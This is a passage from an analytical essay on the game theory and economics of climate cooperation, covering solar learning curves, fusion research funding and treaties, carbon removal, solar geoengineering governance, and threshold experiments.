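Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, studied how the shale gas boom affected innovation. They found that it lowered emissions in the short run but made clean energy research less profitable. In their model, companies improve gas technology instead, and clean energy falls so far behind that long-run emissions are higher than they would be without shale gas. With a carbon tax and larger subsidies for clean research, the boom would have been beneficial in the model.

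The model assumes that innovation responds mainly to the American market, but since the boom began, China has made solar panels cheap for everyone, including Americans. This weakens the model's prediction but not its reasoning. A technology that moves every country halfway to zero emissions can still make the remaining cuts harder, because it lowers the price that clean energy has to beat.

### Can adoption keep itself going?

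Optimists argue that solar power and batteries have escaped this trap because growing sales lower costs, which increases sales further and makes policy less and less necessary. Nijsse, Mercure, Ameli and colleagues (2023), in *The Momentum of the Solar Energy Transition*, concluded from simulations that the world may already have passed the point at which solar comes to dominate electricity without further climate policy. Way, Ives, Mealy and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, extrapolated past learning curves and found that a fast switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels.

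If they are right, solar power has an adoption tipping point like those in the tanker and clean technology examples, but the first adopters have already pushed everyone past it.

Dardour and colleagues put the global learning rate for solar farms at 34 per cent, meaning that costs fall by 34 per cent each time total capacity doubles. They also estimate that when costs fall by 1 per cent, annual installations rise by about 1.34 per cent. These estimates allow a rough check on the loop's strength. A doubling of capacity would raise annual installations by a factor of 0.66^−1.34, or about 1.75. The world added 511 gigawatts in 2025 and ended the year with about 2,390, so additions were 21 per cent of the total. After the next doubling they would be about 890 gigawatts out of 4,780, or 19 per cent. The loop therefore sustains solar power's growth on these numbers, but at a gradually falling rate,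 and wind power's growth slows faster.

That calculation also ignores the fact that all the solar farms in a region produce during the same hours, so each new one lowers the price that the others can get. Dardour and colleagues report that midday prices have fallen in several markets and that grid operators increasingly tell solar farms to switch off. Developers have responded by adding batteries, and a quarter of new large solar capacity had them in 2025. In *The Price Is Wrong*, Christophers (2024) argues that investors care about profit rather than cost, and that wind and solar farms earn too little, too unpredictably, for private investors to build enough of them without public support. Batteries have become much cheaper since he wrote, which helps, but long-term government-backed contracts still make these projects far easier to finance.

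Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026), in *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, fitted ten versions of simple games to historical carbon dioxide emissions and found that free riding explained them better than coordination did. If countries were close to a tipping point, one would expect coordination to explain them better. But most of those emissions date from before clean energy was cheap, so the result describes the incentives countries faced then. The incentive to free ride may now be fading for electricity and cars while it persists for steel, cement, aviation and farming, and a model that treats all emissions alike would have trouble detecting that difference.

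## Fusion power and who would pay to invent it

Rosenberg hopes that fusion power will provide clean energy too cheap to refuse. A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, at temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius. It would emit no carbon dioxide and, unlike a solar farm, could run all night. But nobody has built one that supplies electricity, and someone has to pay for the years of research still needed.

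### Free riding on an invention

An invention is a best-shot good, meaning that one country's success can supply everyone, so each country would rather somebody else paid for it. Rosenberg doubts that an invention's owner could keep it secret. He imagines a farmer who discovers that manure improves crops and spreads it at night so the neighbours won't notice. Secrecy makes the work worse, and the secret probably won't last. He expects governments to steal a fusion design more readily than a consumer product, since cheap energy would lower the costs of every industry. He also notes that moral and political pressure overrode the patents on early AIDS drugs.

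Rosenberg allows an exception for an inventor whose own gain exceeds the cost of the research. That gain could include profits from a head start, a more productive economy and less climate damage at home. An inventor who cares about climate damage also has a reason to give the technology away. Rosenberg thinks threatened countries might take it by force if the owner refused to share it.

Patents only modestly increase what a country would pay for research. In the five-country example, an invention that lowers c from 5 to 1 is worth 9 to each country. With a patent, the inventor's country could charge each of the other four at most 1 to use it, because at any higher fee they would do better not to adopt it. The patent therefore raises what the inventor's country would pay for the research from 9 to 13, while the invention is worth 45 to the group.

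Fusion may be harder to copy than manuring, though. Someone who stole the design would still need a supply of superconducting magnets and engineers who know how to run the machine. The Dutch company ASML has kept its monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking equipment for years, even though anyone can read its patents. If fusion is similar, companies have more reason to invent it, but they can also charge more for it, and high prices would slow its spread to the countries that burn the most coal.

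### Research is worth little if nobody adopts the result

Governments could agree to share the cost of research. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, found that such treaties generally do no better than treaties to cut emissions, except when the technology has increasing returns to adoption.

Even after paying for the invention, countries still have to adopt it. Suppose there are 20 countries, each adoption brings every country a benefit of 1, and adopting the technology costs a country 9.5. Ten countries can gain by adopting it together, and if one left, the other nine would stop, so a treaty with ten members is stable. Each member nets 0.5 and each outsider gets 10, for a total of 105. If all 20 adopted, the total would be 210. Countries that foresee only ten adopting will value the research at half of what it could achieve.

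*Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2010) reached a more hopeful conclusion by letting research spending determine the cost of adoption. Its example again has 20 countries, and each adoption is worth 1 to every country, but adopting costs 225/M, where M is total research spending.

| Arrangement | Research spending | Cost of adopting | Countries that adopt | Average payoff |
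|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Research until adoption pays for itself | 225 | 1 | 20 | 7.75 |
| 16 countries fund research and adopt together | 60 | 3.75 | 16 | 10 |
| All 20 countries do so | 67 | 3.35 | 20 | 13.29 |

At M = 225, adopting costs a country no more than its own benefit, so all 20 adopt without a treaty. (At exactly 225 they are indifferent, but slightly more research would make adopting the better choice.) Each country gets 20, pays 1 to adopt and 11.25 for its share of the research, and so gains 7.75 overall. If one country withheld its 11.25 and the others did not replace the money, adoption would cost 1.05, nobody would adopt, and that country would lose its 7.75 gain. Paying is therefore an equilibrium. But if nobody else pays, a country would have to spend 225 alone to gain 19, so no research is also an equilibrium.

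An attainable breakthrough can thus turn a prisoner's dilemma over emissions into a coordination game over research money. Countries still have to agree on who pays. Twelve of them could pay 18.75 each and keep 0.25, while the other eight paid nothing and kept 19. This arrangement is also stable, because if one of the twelve stopped paying, the other eleven would lose money by continuing. The possibility of free riding also weakens the equilibrium in which all 20 pay, since if one country withheld its share, the other 19 could cover it for about 0.6 each and still come out well ahead.

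Spending 225 is also wasteful, since the best plan needs only 67, but the extra spending removes the need to enforce adoption. Under the cheaper plans, adopting costs each member more than three times its own benefit, so a treaty has to hold members to it. Each member of the group of 16 gets 8.5, but a member that left while the others carried on would get 15.

### When nobody knows the size of the bill

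In Hoel and de Zeeuw's model, countries know that spending 225 will be enough to develop the technology, but nobody knows that any given sum would be enough for fusion. If the research has only an even chance of working, each country expects 9.5 in return for its 11.25, and the project isn't worth funding even for the group as a whole. The chance of success has to be at least 59 per cent.

Uncertainty about the amount needed causes a different problem, because it can turn the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that success is certain with enough funding, but the amount required could be anything from 125 to 325 units, all equally likely, and countries must commit their money before they find out. Within that range, each extra unit of spending raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. That is worth 1.9 units to the group but only 0.095 to the country that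 pays, so each country does better to keep its money. For full funding to remain an equilibrium, countries would have to know the required amount to within about 4 per cent either way.

Jaakkola and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Non-Cooperative and Cooperative Climate Policies with Anticipated Breakthrough Technology*, model research into a breakthrough technology, with fusion as their example. In the model, no known amount of research guarantees a breakthrough, but each addition to the world's stock of knowledge makes one slightly more likely in any given year. Everyone can use the technology as soon as it is invented. Countries then free ride both by emitting too much and by spending too little on research. They may also pollute more and invest less than they otherwise would to push others into doing more.

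The assumption that everyone can copy the invention immediately matters a great deal here. Jaakkola and van der Ploeg note that in models of patent races, where the winner keeps a monopoly, firms can spend too much on research because each wants to be first. Fusion probably falls somewhere between immediate copying and a lasting monopoly.

They also consider countries cooperating on research but not on carbon prices, which seems politically easier. In the case they consider realistic, countries spend less on research than they would under full cooperation, because a clean technology is worth less where fossil fuels are lightly taxed. Carbon prices are still needed even when there is hope of a breakthrough. In one simulation, a breakthrough that cuts the cost of clean energy by 90 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, yet the best carbon tax still starts at $154 per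 tonne of carbon, or about $42 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Gersbach and Riekhof propose in *Technology Treaties and Climate Change* that countries auction emission permits and use some of the revenue to top up what inventors earn from licences. They find that under plausible conditions this brings more innovation and lower emissions than permit trading alone. But the scheme requires an international permit market, so governments would already have to have solved part of the collective action problem.

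Countries may also be unsure whether others will adopt a new technology. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) extends Barrett's model of increasing returns to a case where some countries can adopt a breakthrough technology earlier than others. The early group gains only if the later group follows, and the later group has no reason to adopt unless the early group already has. Both groups may therefore adopt the technology, or neither may, depending on what the early group expects. Narita and Wagner suggest that long-term temperature targets could help by giving countries a reason to expect others to adopt eventually, although a target that few governments seem likely to meet would presumably do little to change expectations.

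### Taking carbon dioxide out of the air

A breakthrough might instead make it cheaper to remove carbon dioxide after countries have emitted it. *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) considers machines that use chemicals to capture the gas from the air so that it can be stored underground. Economists call this a backstop technology, one that is expensive but available in almost any quantity at a steady price. Barrett cited estimates of $100 to $200 per tonne, but the first commercial plants have cost several times as much.

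In his simulations, 100 countries can each remove up to 10 units, and each unit removed is worth 1 to every country. The table compares two costs for a treaty that covers only air capture.

| Cost of removing one unit | Countries that sign | Total gain | Gain if all 100 took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.5 | 80 | 16,400 | 20,500 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 16,100 | 80,500 |

Making air capture 75 per cent cheaper leaves the world slightly worse off because a smaller group can then gain by acting without the rest. The same thing happened in the five-country example when c fell from 5 to 2.5.

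Barrett found that the cheaper version of air capture brings larger gains when the same treaty also covers emissions cuts. The gains from air capture keep 20 countries in the treaty, and they make far deeper cuts than the three members of the usual emissions treaty. The total gain is then 63,960, compared with 26,638 from separate treaties, though full cooperation would bring 580,500. At the higher cost, the combined treaty fails because its 80 members would have to make such expensive cuts that they would be better off leaving.

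### Who is paying for fusion

Rosenberg's essay puts total investment in fusion companies that had disclosed their funding at about $2.4 billion. That figure comes from a November 2021 *Nature* article and was out of date within weeks, when the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) announced it had raised $1.8 billion. By mid-2024, shortly after the essay appeared, the total was about $7.1 billion, judging by later totals in World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*. By July 2026 it had reached $14.24 billion, including $4.48 billion raised in the previous year, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

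These totals come from surveys by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade body. Its 2026 survey covered 56 companies. The total in an EU count of 77 companies is higher, at €13 billion (about $15.2 billion) by September 2025. ANS's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025) reports that American companies had received 53 per cent of that money and that China came second.

Rosenberg wrote that the scientific barriers made such investment "look irrational even to the most risk-prone entrepreneur". Many investors evidently disagree. They could be wrong, and early investors can profit from selling their shares even if no plant ever opens. But fear of copying has not kept private investors away. Some of the first customers also want a steady supply of electricity, which they need not share with anyone. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion Energy, and Google from CFS, largely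 for data centres. These early customers may help fusion develop, as satellite builders did for solar cells.

*全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), reports that fusion companies expect to need an average of $2.7 billion each to reach commercial power. That would be about $150 billion for all 56, ten times what they have raised. The world needs only one of them to succeed, but nobody knows which one will. About half of the companies hold the hot fuel in place with magnets, a fifth compress it with lasers or similar devices, and others combine the methods, so some of the apparent duplication protects against the failure of any one approach.

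Governments paid for nearly all fusion research until recently. Their largest project is ITER, an experimental reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The EU is responsible for 45 per cent of the construction and has spent €6.8 billion on its share, according to Fusion for Energy's *Investment in fusion private sector initiatives reaches 13 billion EUR*. The other six members contribute about 9 per cent each, and every member gets access to the results.

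The ITER agreement looks like a research treaty that works, at least in the sense that its members have kept contributing. One reason they do is that they contribute mostly components, so they can spend the money in their own industries. This arrangement has also made ITER slower and more expensive, because factories on three continents have to make parts that fit together. In 2006 the partners expected to switch the machine on in 2016 at a cost of about €5 billion, but cost estimates have since risen to more than €20 billion. Under the schedule ITER's managers presented in 2024, the machine will begin research in 2034 and first run on deuterium and tritium in 2039, though it will never generate electricity.

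### What the machines have achieved

Physicists measure progress by the gain (Q), the fusion energy a machine produces divided by the energy that heats the fuel. Only one machine has exceeded a gain of 1, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's site. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, produced 3.15 megajoules from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse in December 2022, but its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

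A power plant needs a gain much higher than 1. Suppose its heaters turn half of their electricity into heat in the fuel, and its turbines turn 40 per cent of the reactor's heat back into electricity. The gain then has to be 4 just to run the heaters, with no electricity left to cool the magnets or to sell.

CFS is building SPARC in Massachusetts and expects it to exceed a gain of 10. In 2021 the company was aiming to show net energy by 2025. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company has raised $4 billion in total and plans to follow SPARC with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia, in the early 2030s. Helion promised in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. In the industry survey, 71 per cent of companies expected a fusion plant to be supplying a grid by the 2030s, but no company has yet shown that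 it can generate power on a commercial scale (Stanciuc, 2026, *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each*).

Even if SPARC succeeds, some hard problems will remain. Fusion releases fast neutrons, which damage the reactor's walls, and no existing facility can test materials under the conditions they would face in a power plant. Tritium is also scarce. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 55 kilograms a year, roughly twice the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own from lithium. Companies in the survey named both problems among their main long-term challenges.

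Even if ARC opens on time, one plant will make no visible difference to emissions. The world would need about 10,000 like it to produce all of today's electricity. The solar farms built in 2025 will produce about as much electricity each year as 230 ARC plants.

### How cheap fusion would have to be

A fusion plant would use very little fuel, so the price of its electricity would depend mainly on the cost of building it. The next table assumes that a plant runs 90 per cent of the time for 40 years, costs $15 per megawatt-hour to operate and must earn its investors 7 per cent a year. The first three competitors' prices are 2025 figures from Dardour and colleagues, and the last is an illustration.

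| Competitor | Its cost per megawatt-hour | Most a fusion plant could cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plant in Germany, Italy or Japan | up to $100 | $8,900 |
| Steady solar power with batteries, at good sites | $54 to $82 | $4,100 to $7,000 |
| New gas plant in the United States | $53 | $4,000 |
| Existing coal or gas plant with cheap fuel | $30 | $1,600 |

Published estimates suggest that early plants will miss most of these targets. *Can Fusion Energy Be Cost-Competitive and Commercially Viable?* (Lindley, Roulstone, Locatelli and colleagues, 2023) projects that the first magnetic fusion plants will produce electricity for more than about $150 per megawatt-hour. On the table's assumptions, that price corresponds to a plant costing $14,000 per kilowatt, slightly less than the two fission reactors that recently opened at Vogtle in the US state of Georgia. If ARC cost $4 billion,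 as much as CFS has raised so far, that would be $10,000 per kilowatt, and its electricity would cost about $110 per megawatt-hour.

Fusion could still be useful at prices well above that of an existing coal plant. *The Value of Fusion Energy to a Decarbonized United States Electric Grid* (Schwartz, Ricks, Kolemen and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an American grid without carbon emissions would support 100 gigawatts of fusion if plants cost somewhere between $2,700 and $7,500 per kilowatt, depending mostly on how cheap the alternatives were. This estimate assumes a grid that has already stopped using fossil fuels, so fusion at those prices would make a strict climate policy cheaper, but the policy would still be needed.

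To do what Rosenberg wants, fusion has to beat the figure in the last row of the table, which fossil fuel owners could lower further by cutting their prices. At $1,600 per kilowatt, turbines, generators and cooling leave little money for the reactor. If the first plant cost $10,000 per kilowatt and costs fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number built, as they do for many factory-made goods, the industry would reach $1,600 after about 300 plants. At 5 per cent per doubling, it would need 36 doublings, which would mean more plants than the world could ever use. Fission reactors in the United States and France became more expensive as their builders gained experience, so the slower rate is not especially pessimistic. Companies that plan small, identical reactors hope to do better, but nobody will know whether they can until they have built several.

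### What governments promised to spend

At the 2015 Paris climate conference, 20 countries launched Mission Innovation, a promise to double their public spending on clean energy research within five years, from about $15 billion a year to about $30 billion. More governments joined later, but by 2020 the members had added only around $6 billion a year. When they renewed the initiative in 2021, they set common research goals but no new target for doubling their spending.

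Free riding would produce a shortfall like this, but the shortfall is weak evidence of it, because governments also miss domestic spending targets, each member chose its own baseline, and spending still rose by $6 billion. But the pledge lacked the feature that made research a coordination game in Hoel and de Zeeuw's example. Doubling was a round number, and no finance minister had reason to think that the last billion would decide whether a breakthrough happened. ITER's members, by contrast, know that the machine cannot run if one of them fails to deliver its magnets, which makes each contribution much harder to withhold.

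## Solar geoengineering, which one country could do alone

Even with cheap fusion, every country would have to replace its own power plants. With solar geoengineering, one country could cool the planet for everyone by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Free riding would then matter much less, but countries that want different amounts of cooling would have a new reason to quarrel.

### How it would work and what it would cost

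The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms reflective droplets that last a year or two. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 formed such droplets naturally and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, an article on an information site about reflecting sunlight, estimates that 1°C of cooling would require roughly 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and hundreds of specially designed aircraft, which would take at least two decades to develop and build. Nobody has tried this on a scale that would affect the climate.

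The droplets would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, which endangers corals and shellfish. The droplets would also destroy some ozone and could change rainfall.

Early cost estimates were very low. *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering* (Barrett, 2008) cites figures of $1 billion and $8 billion a year for offsetting the warming from greenhouse gases. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs* (Smith and Wagner, 2018) puts the average at $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years of a programme that starts small. *The Cost of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Through 2100* (Smith, 2020) estimates about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, while Physics World gives $43 billion a year for 1°C of cooling. Even the highest of these estimates is about a seventh of the $300 billion a year that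 rich countries have promised to raise in climate finance. None of them includes possible harm from side effects.

### Why low cost reverses the incentive

Solar geoengineering is a best-shot good, since one country's programme would cool the whole planet. Barrett argues that if the programme is worth its cost to the country that would benefit most, somebody will almost certainly try it. If the cost is too high for any one country, several could share it, but then both using geoengineering and not using it are equilibria.

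Barrett's example only weakly supports his conclusion. He cites an estimate that climate change would cost the United States the equivalent of $2.5 billion a year. That would justify a programme costing $1 billion, but not one costing $8 billion or $18 billion. But economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage considerably. The United States would gain by paying for an $18 billion programme alone if 1°C of cooling were worth more than about 0.06 per cent of its output.

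Barrett thinks the harder question is who should decide. He compares it with the decision over the last known stocks of smallpox virus, held in American and Russian laboratories. When WHO asked its members in 1998, 74 countries wanted to destroy the stocks, four were undecided and only Russia wanted to keep them. The United States then sided with Russia, and governments agreed to let both keep their samples for research. Barrett praises the consensus, but it also gave the two countries that had the virus what they wanted.

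### The country that wants the most cooling

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) modelled what happens when countries disagree about the right amount of cooling. In his model, each country can add as much cooling as it likes at no cost, and none can remove what another has added. The country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, therefore sets the level for all.

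Suppose five countries of equal size each want somewhere between 0 and 1°C of cooling. A country loses 3 points for every tenth of a degree beyond what it wants and 1 point for every tenth short of it, because too much cooling seems riskier than too little.

| Country | Cooling it wants | Loss with no cooling | Loss at 0.4°C | Loss at 1°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| B | 0.4°C | 4 | 0 | 18 |
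| C | 0.5°C | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| D | 0.6°C | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| E | 1°C | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 25 | 21 | 75 |

If the other countries stop at 0.6°C, E adds another 0.4°C. The resulting 1°C of cooling is the only level that can be a Nash equilibrium, and it is three times as bad for the group as no geoengineering. Compared with no cooling, E gains 10 and the other four countries lose a total of 60.

Weitzman proposes that countries vote on the level of cooling, with three-quarters of the votes needed to raise it and only a quarter to lower it. In the example, four countries vote to go from zero to 0.4°C. Only three want to go further, which is too few, and A cannot lower the level by itself. The level therefore stays at 0.4°C, where the total loss is smallest. The rule leads to this level because another tenth of a degree adds 3 points of loss for each country that already has enough and removes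 1 point for each that wants more. It reduces the total loss only if more than three-quarters of the countries want it.

The rule works this well because every country in the model loses the same amount per tenth of a degree. If E faced famine and A only a slightly shorter growing season, the vote count would not reflect the difference. Weitzman also suggests weighting votes by population. India and China have about 35 per cent of the world's people, so together they could block any increase and force any reduction, while the United States would have about 4 per cent of the votes. He admits the proposal is almost surely naive.

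Enforcement is also a problem, because E would gain 6 points by ignoring the vote. But the others would have to restrain only one country, whereas an emissions treaty has to keep nearly everyone contributing. They could also pay E to accept 0.4°C. Each of them would gain at least 10 points from that, so any one of them could compensate E in full and still benefit. However, paying a country to hold back might encourage others to make the same threat.

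### Who could be the free driver

In practice, the country that most wants cooling may be unable to provide it. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, consider a programme that lowers temperatures by 1°C by mid-century. In their view, about ten states could build the aircraft, including India, Brazil and Japan, but only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead against strong opposition. Either could probably stop any of the others, but they think it is impossible to know in advance whether the two could stop each other.

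A small island state or a billionaire could do little to change the climate. SRM360 estimates that releasing a single planeload of sulphur dioxide would cost around $30 million, mostly for the jet, and would have no meaningful effect on the climate. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the global temperature. A government could not keep a large programme secret either, because of the number of flights. Smith and Wagner expect about 4,000 in the first year, rising by about 4,000 a year to 60,000 in year 15.

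These limits make Weitzman's outcome less likely, but they don't make the decision any fairer. If the United States wanted 0.5°C of cooling and a poor, hot country wanted 1°C, the poor country would have to accept the American choice.

### Coalitions that keep others out

A group of countries might be powerful enough to act where a single country is not. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) used climate model results to study which coalitions would form. They found that members want the coalition to be as small as possible while still strong enough to act, because new members would shift the level of cooling away from what existing members prefer.

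Suppose that C, D and E are together strong enough to act without A and B, and that a coalition adopts the level its middle member wants. The three would choose 0.6°C, the level D wants. If they admitted A and B, C would become the middle member and the level would fall to 0.5°C. C would therefore welcome the newcomers, but D and E would outvote it. An emissions treaty has the opposite problem, because its members struggle to get outsiders to join.

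### Countries that cool and countries that warm

Weitzman assumed that nobody could undo the cooling. A country that objected might conceivably counteract it by releasing a powerful, short-lived greenhouse gas. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, found that this option prevents the free-driver outcome but may lead to a worse one. Countries may escalate, agree that nobody will intervene, or agree on a level of cooling.

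A simplified version with only A and E, and everything measured in tenths of a degree, shows why. Suppose a country's loss is half the square of the gap between the actual cooling and the cooling it wants, plus a quarter of the square of its own effort.

| Outcome | E cools by | A warms by | Net cooling | E's loss | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot respond | 0.67°C | – | 0.67°C | 17 | 22 |
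| Both act alone | 1.2°C | 0.8°C | 0.4°C | 54 | 24 |
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| They agree on a level | 0.4°C | 0 | 0.4°C | 22 | 8 |

When both act alone, E cools more to make up for A's warming. They end up with the same 0.4°C they could have agreed on, at far greater expense, and A is slightly worse off than if it had been unable to respond. But E now prefers a ban to this contest, though it would never have accepted one while it could cool the planet unopposed. To avoid the contest, both would accept either a ban or an agreement on some cooling, though A would push for the ban and E for the cooling.

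People in a laboratory experiment mostly failed to avoid the contest. In *Solar Geoengineering May Lead to Excessive Cooling and High Strategic Uncertainty*, Abatayo, Bosetti, Casari and colleagues (2020) had players choose how much to contribute to a shared good that some wanted more of than others. The players produced too much of it, as Weitzman's model predicts. When they could also cancel one another's contributions, they lost much more and their earnings became very unequal, especially in larger groups.

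Governments that object to another country's solar geoengineering could respond with economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation or perhaps military strikes, according to SRM360. For now, these seem more plausible than deliberate warming to offset the cooling, which nobody has developed as a countermeasure.

### Whether the option weakens emissions cuts

Barrett treats geoengineering and emissions cuts as substitutes. Many scientists fear that geoengineering would replace emissions cuts, and some opposed the publication of a 2006 paper on geoengineering by Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer. Parson and Keith (2024) report that worries about misuse and overreliance have held back research.

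In the five-country emissions game, if cooling removed three-quarters of the harm from warming, b would fall from 2 to 0.5. Full contribution would then leave each country 2.5 worse off than if none contributed, so even a perfectly enforced treaty would no longer be worth having. This weaker incentive to cut emissions is a concern because cooling does nothing about ocean acidification and brings risks of its own.

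Millard-Ball (2012) argued that geoengineering could instead help to solve the collective action problem. Countries have another reason to cut emissions if they expect a desperate neighbour to geoengineer otherwise and they dislike the side effects. Suppose the neighbour will geoengineer unless all five countries contribute, and its programme lowers each of their payoffs by 4. If the other four contribute, the fifth gets 5 by contributing and 8 − 4 = 4 by staying out. Full contribution is now an equilibrium, as it was with a danger threshold.

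This threat works only if the side effects would harm each country by more than 3 and the neighbour really prefers geoengineering to living with the warming. If the neighbour instead sprayed a little more for each country that stayed out, every increase would have to harm the others by more than 3. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2022), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, model the free driver and the emissions treaty together because either can change the other.

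Experiments so far give little support to the fear that geoengineering will lead people to cut emissions less. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge About Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, offered carbon offsets to more than 650 people in Germany. Those who had read about aerosol injection bought more offsets, if anything. Cherry, Kroll, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Climate Cooperation in the Shadow of Solar Geoengineering*, found no sign that the prospect of geoengineering made players in a group game contribute less.

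But these were ordinary people spending small sums, and many of them probably found the idea alarming, whereas an oil company might find it useful. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that domestic opposition from fuel producers is the main obstacle to climate policy. If they are right, we need to know whether a cheap way to postpone cuts would strengthen the producers' case with governments, and we can't learn that from offset purchases.

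### What happens if the spraying stops

Barrett considers the particles' short life a safety feature because a country could stop if something went wrong. But it also makes a sudden stop dangerous. If a programme that had been masking 1°C of warming ended abruptly, most of that warming would return within years, whereas at recent rates it would take around four decades to build up. Farmers and ecosystems would have very little time to adapt.

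*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that countries could usually prevent termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a programme stopped suddenly. A pause of a few months would do little harm, and any country with suitable aircraft could take over. Barrett argues that a country with reason to start a programme would have at least as much reason to continue it, unless emissions cuts had removed the need for it. A war or economic collapse that grounded every fleet could still cause a termination shock, so it would be sensible to keep spare aircraft in several countries.

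The same incentive makes a programme difficult to end. Weitzman cites calculations that about 70 per cent of the increase in carbon dioxide would still be in the air a century after all emissions stopped, and about 40 per cent after a thousand years. Countries that began spraying as a temporary measure would have to continue for centuries, remove the carbon dioxide, or let the warming return gradually. Barrett doubts that they could credibly promise to use geoengineering only for a while, because they would feel less pressure to cut emissions if it worked.

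### The position in 2026

More than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik in October for a three-day closed summit on deliberately intervening in the climate. They were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Funding for research on reflecting sunlight nearly tripled in 2025, according to Geoengineering Monitor, which campaigns against the technology. A publicly funded £57 million British programme announced that year allows for small outdoor experiments.

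Private companies have entered the field too. Geoengineering Monitor reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli and American start-up, has raised $60 million, the largest funding round so far. Make Sunsets releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Stardust cannot sell cooling to households the way a solar company sells electricity, because households that didn't pay would be cooled anyway. Its likely buyers are governments, and it has an interest in persuading them that they need its product.

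Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned geoengineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against state and federal bans on research, partly on the grounds that the public needs to learn about the technology's faults as well as its benefits. Hundreds of researchers disagree and have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding. Researchers quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) conclude that international law also points towards not using it.

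Governments have agreed on very little about solar geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for restraint on large-scale geoengineering, but their decision is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention. In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group, then withdrew the proposal when governments could not agree on it.

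Kelkar (2026) writes in *Weather sovereignty* that the US and Chinese governments have begun to describe control of the atmosphere as a matter of national security. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly pursue solar geoengineering for strategic advantage while regulation falls behind. Horton and colleagues recommend direct talks between the United States and China, with poorer countries represented in some way. Barrett wanted governments to regulate geoengineering through a new protocol to the 1992 climate convention, but the United States is leaving that convention.

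## Experiments on a shared danger with a known threshold

A danger threshold might end free riding by making it ruinous, whereas an invention can end it by making emissions cuts cheap. In the earlier five-country example, a country that dropped out when all five contributions were needed to avert a loss of 10 got −2 instead of 5. Economists have used real money to test whether people respond to a danger like this, and the results depend heavily on how precisely the players know the threshold.

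### How a danger can replace enforcement

*Free-Rider Problems in the Production of Collective Goods* (1987), by the philosopher Jean Hampton, distinguishes public goods that grow with each contribution from those that are provided all at once or not at all. Half a bridge, for example, carries no traffic. If a village needs every household's labour to finish one, no household can skip the work and still use the bridge, so each wants to help if it expects the rest to. Philosophers call this an assurance game, which is a kind of coordination game. If the bridge needs only some of the households, they may quarrel over which ones should work, but once just enough have agreed, none of those households gains by quitting.

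Each cut in emissions usually helps stabilize the climate a little. Barrett adds a threshold, supposing that a catastrophe follows unless total cuts reach a certain level. In one example with 20 countries, each unit cut by any country is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. To avoid the catastrophe, the countries have to cut 600 units in total, or 30 each.

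Suppose 19 countries cut 30 units each and the twentieth considers cutting only 1. Its costs would fall from 450 to 0.5, but it would lose 29 from worse gradual warming, leaving it 420.5 better off before counting the catastrophe. It would therefore cut only 1 if the catastrophe would cost it 400, but would make the full cut if the catastrophe would cost it 450, without any threat of a penalty.

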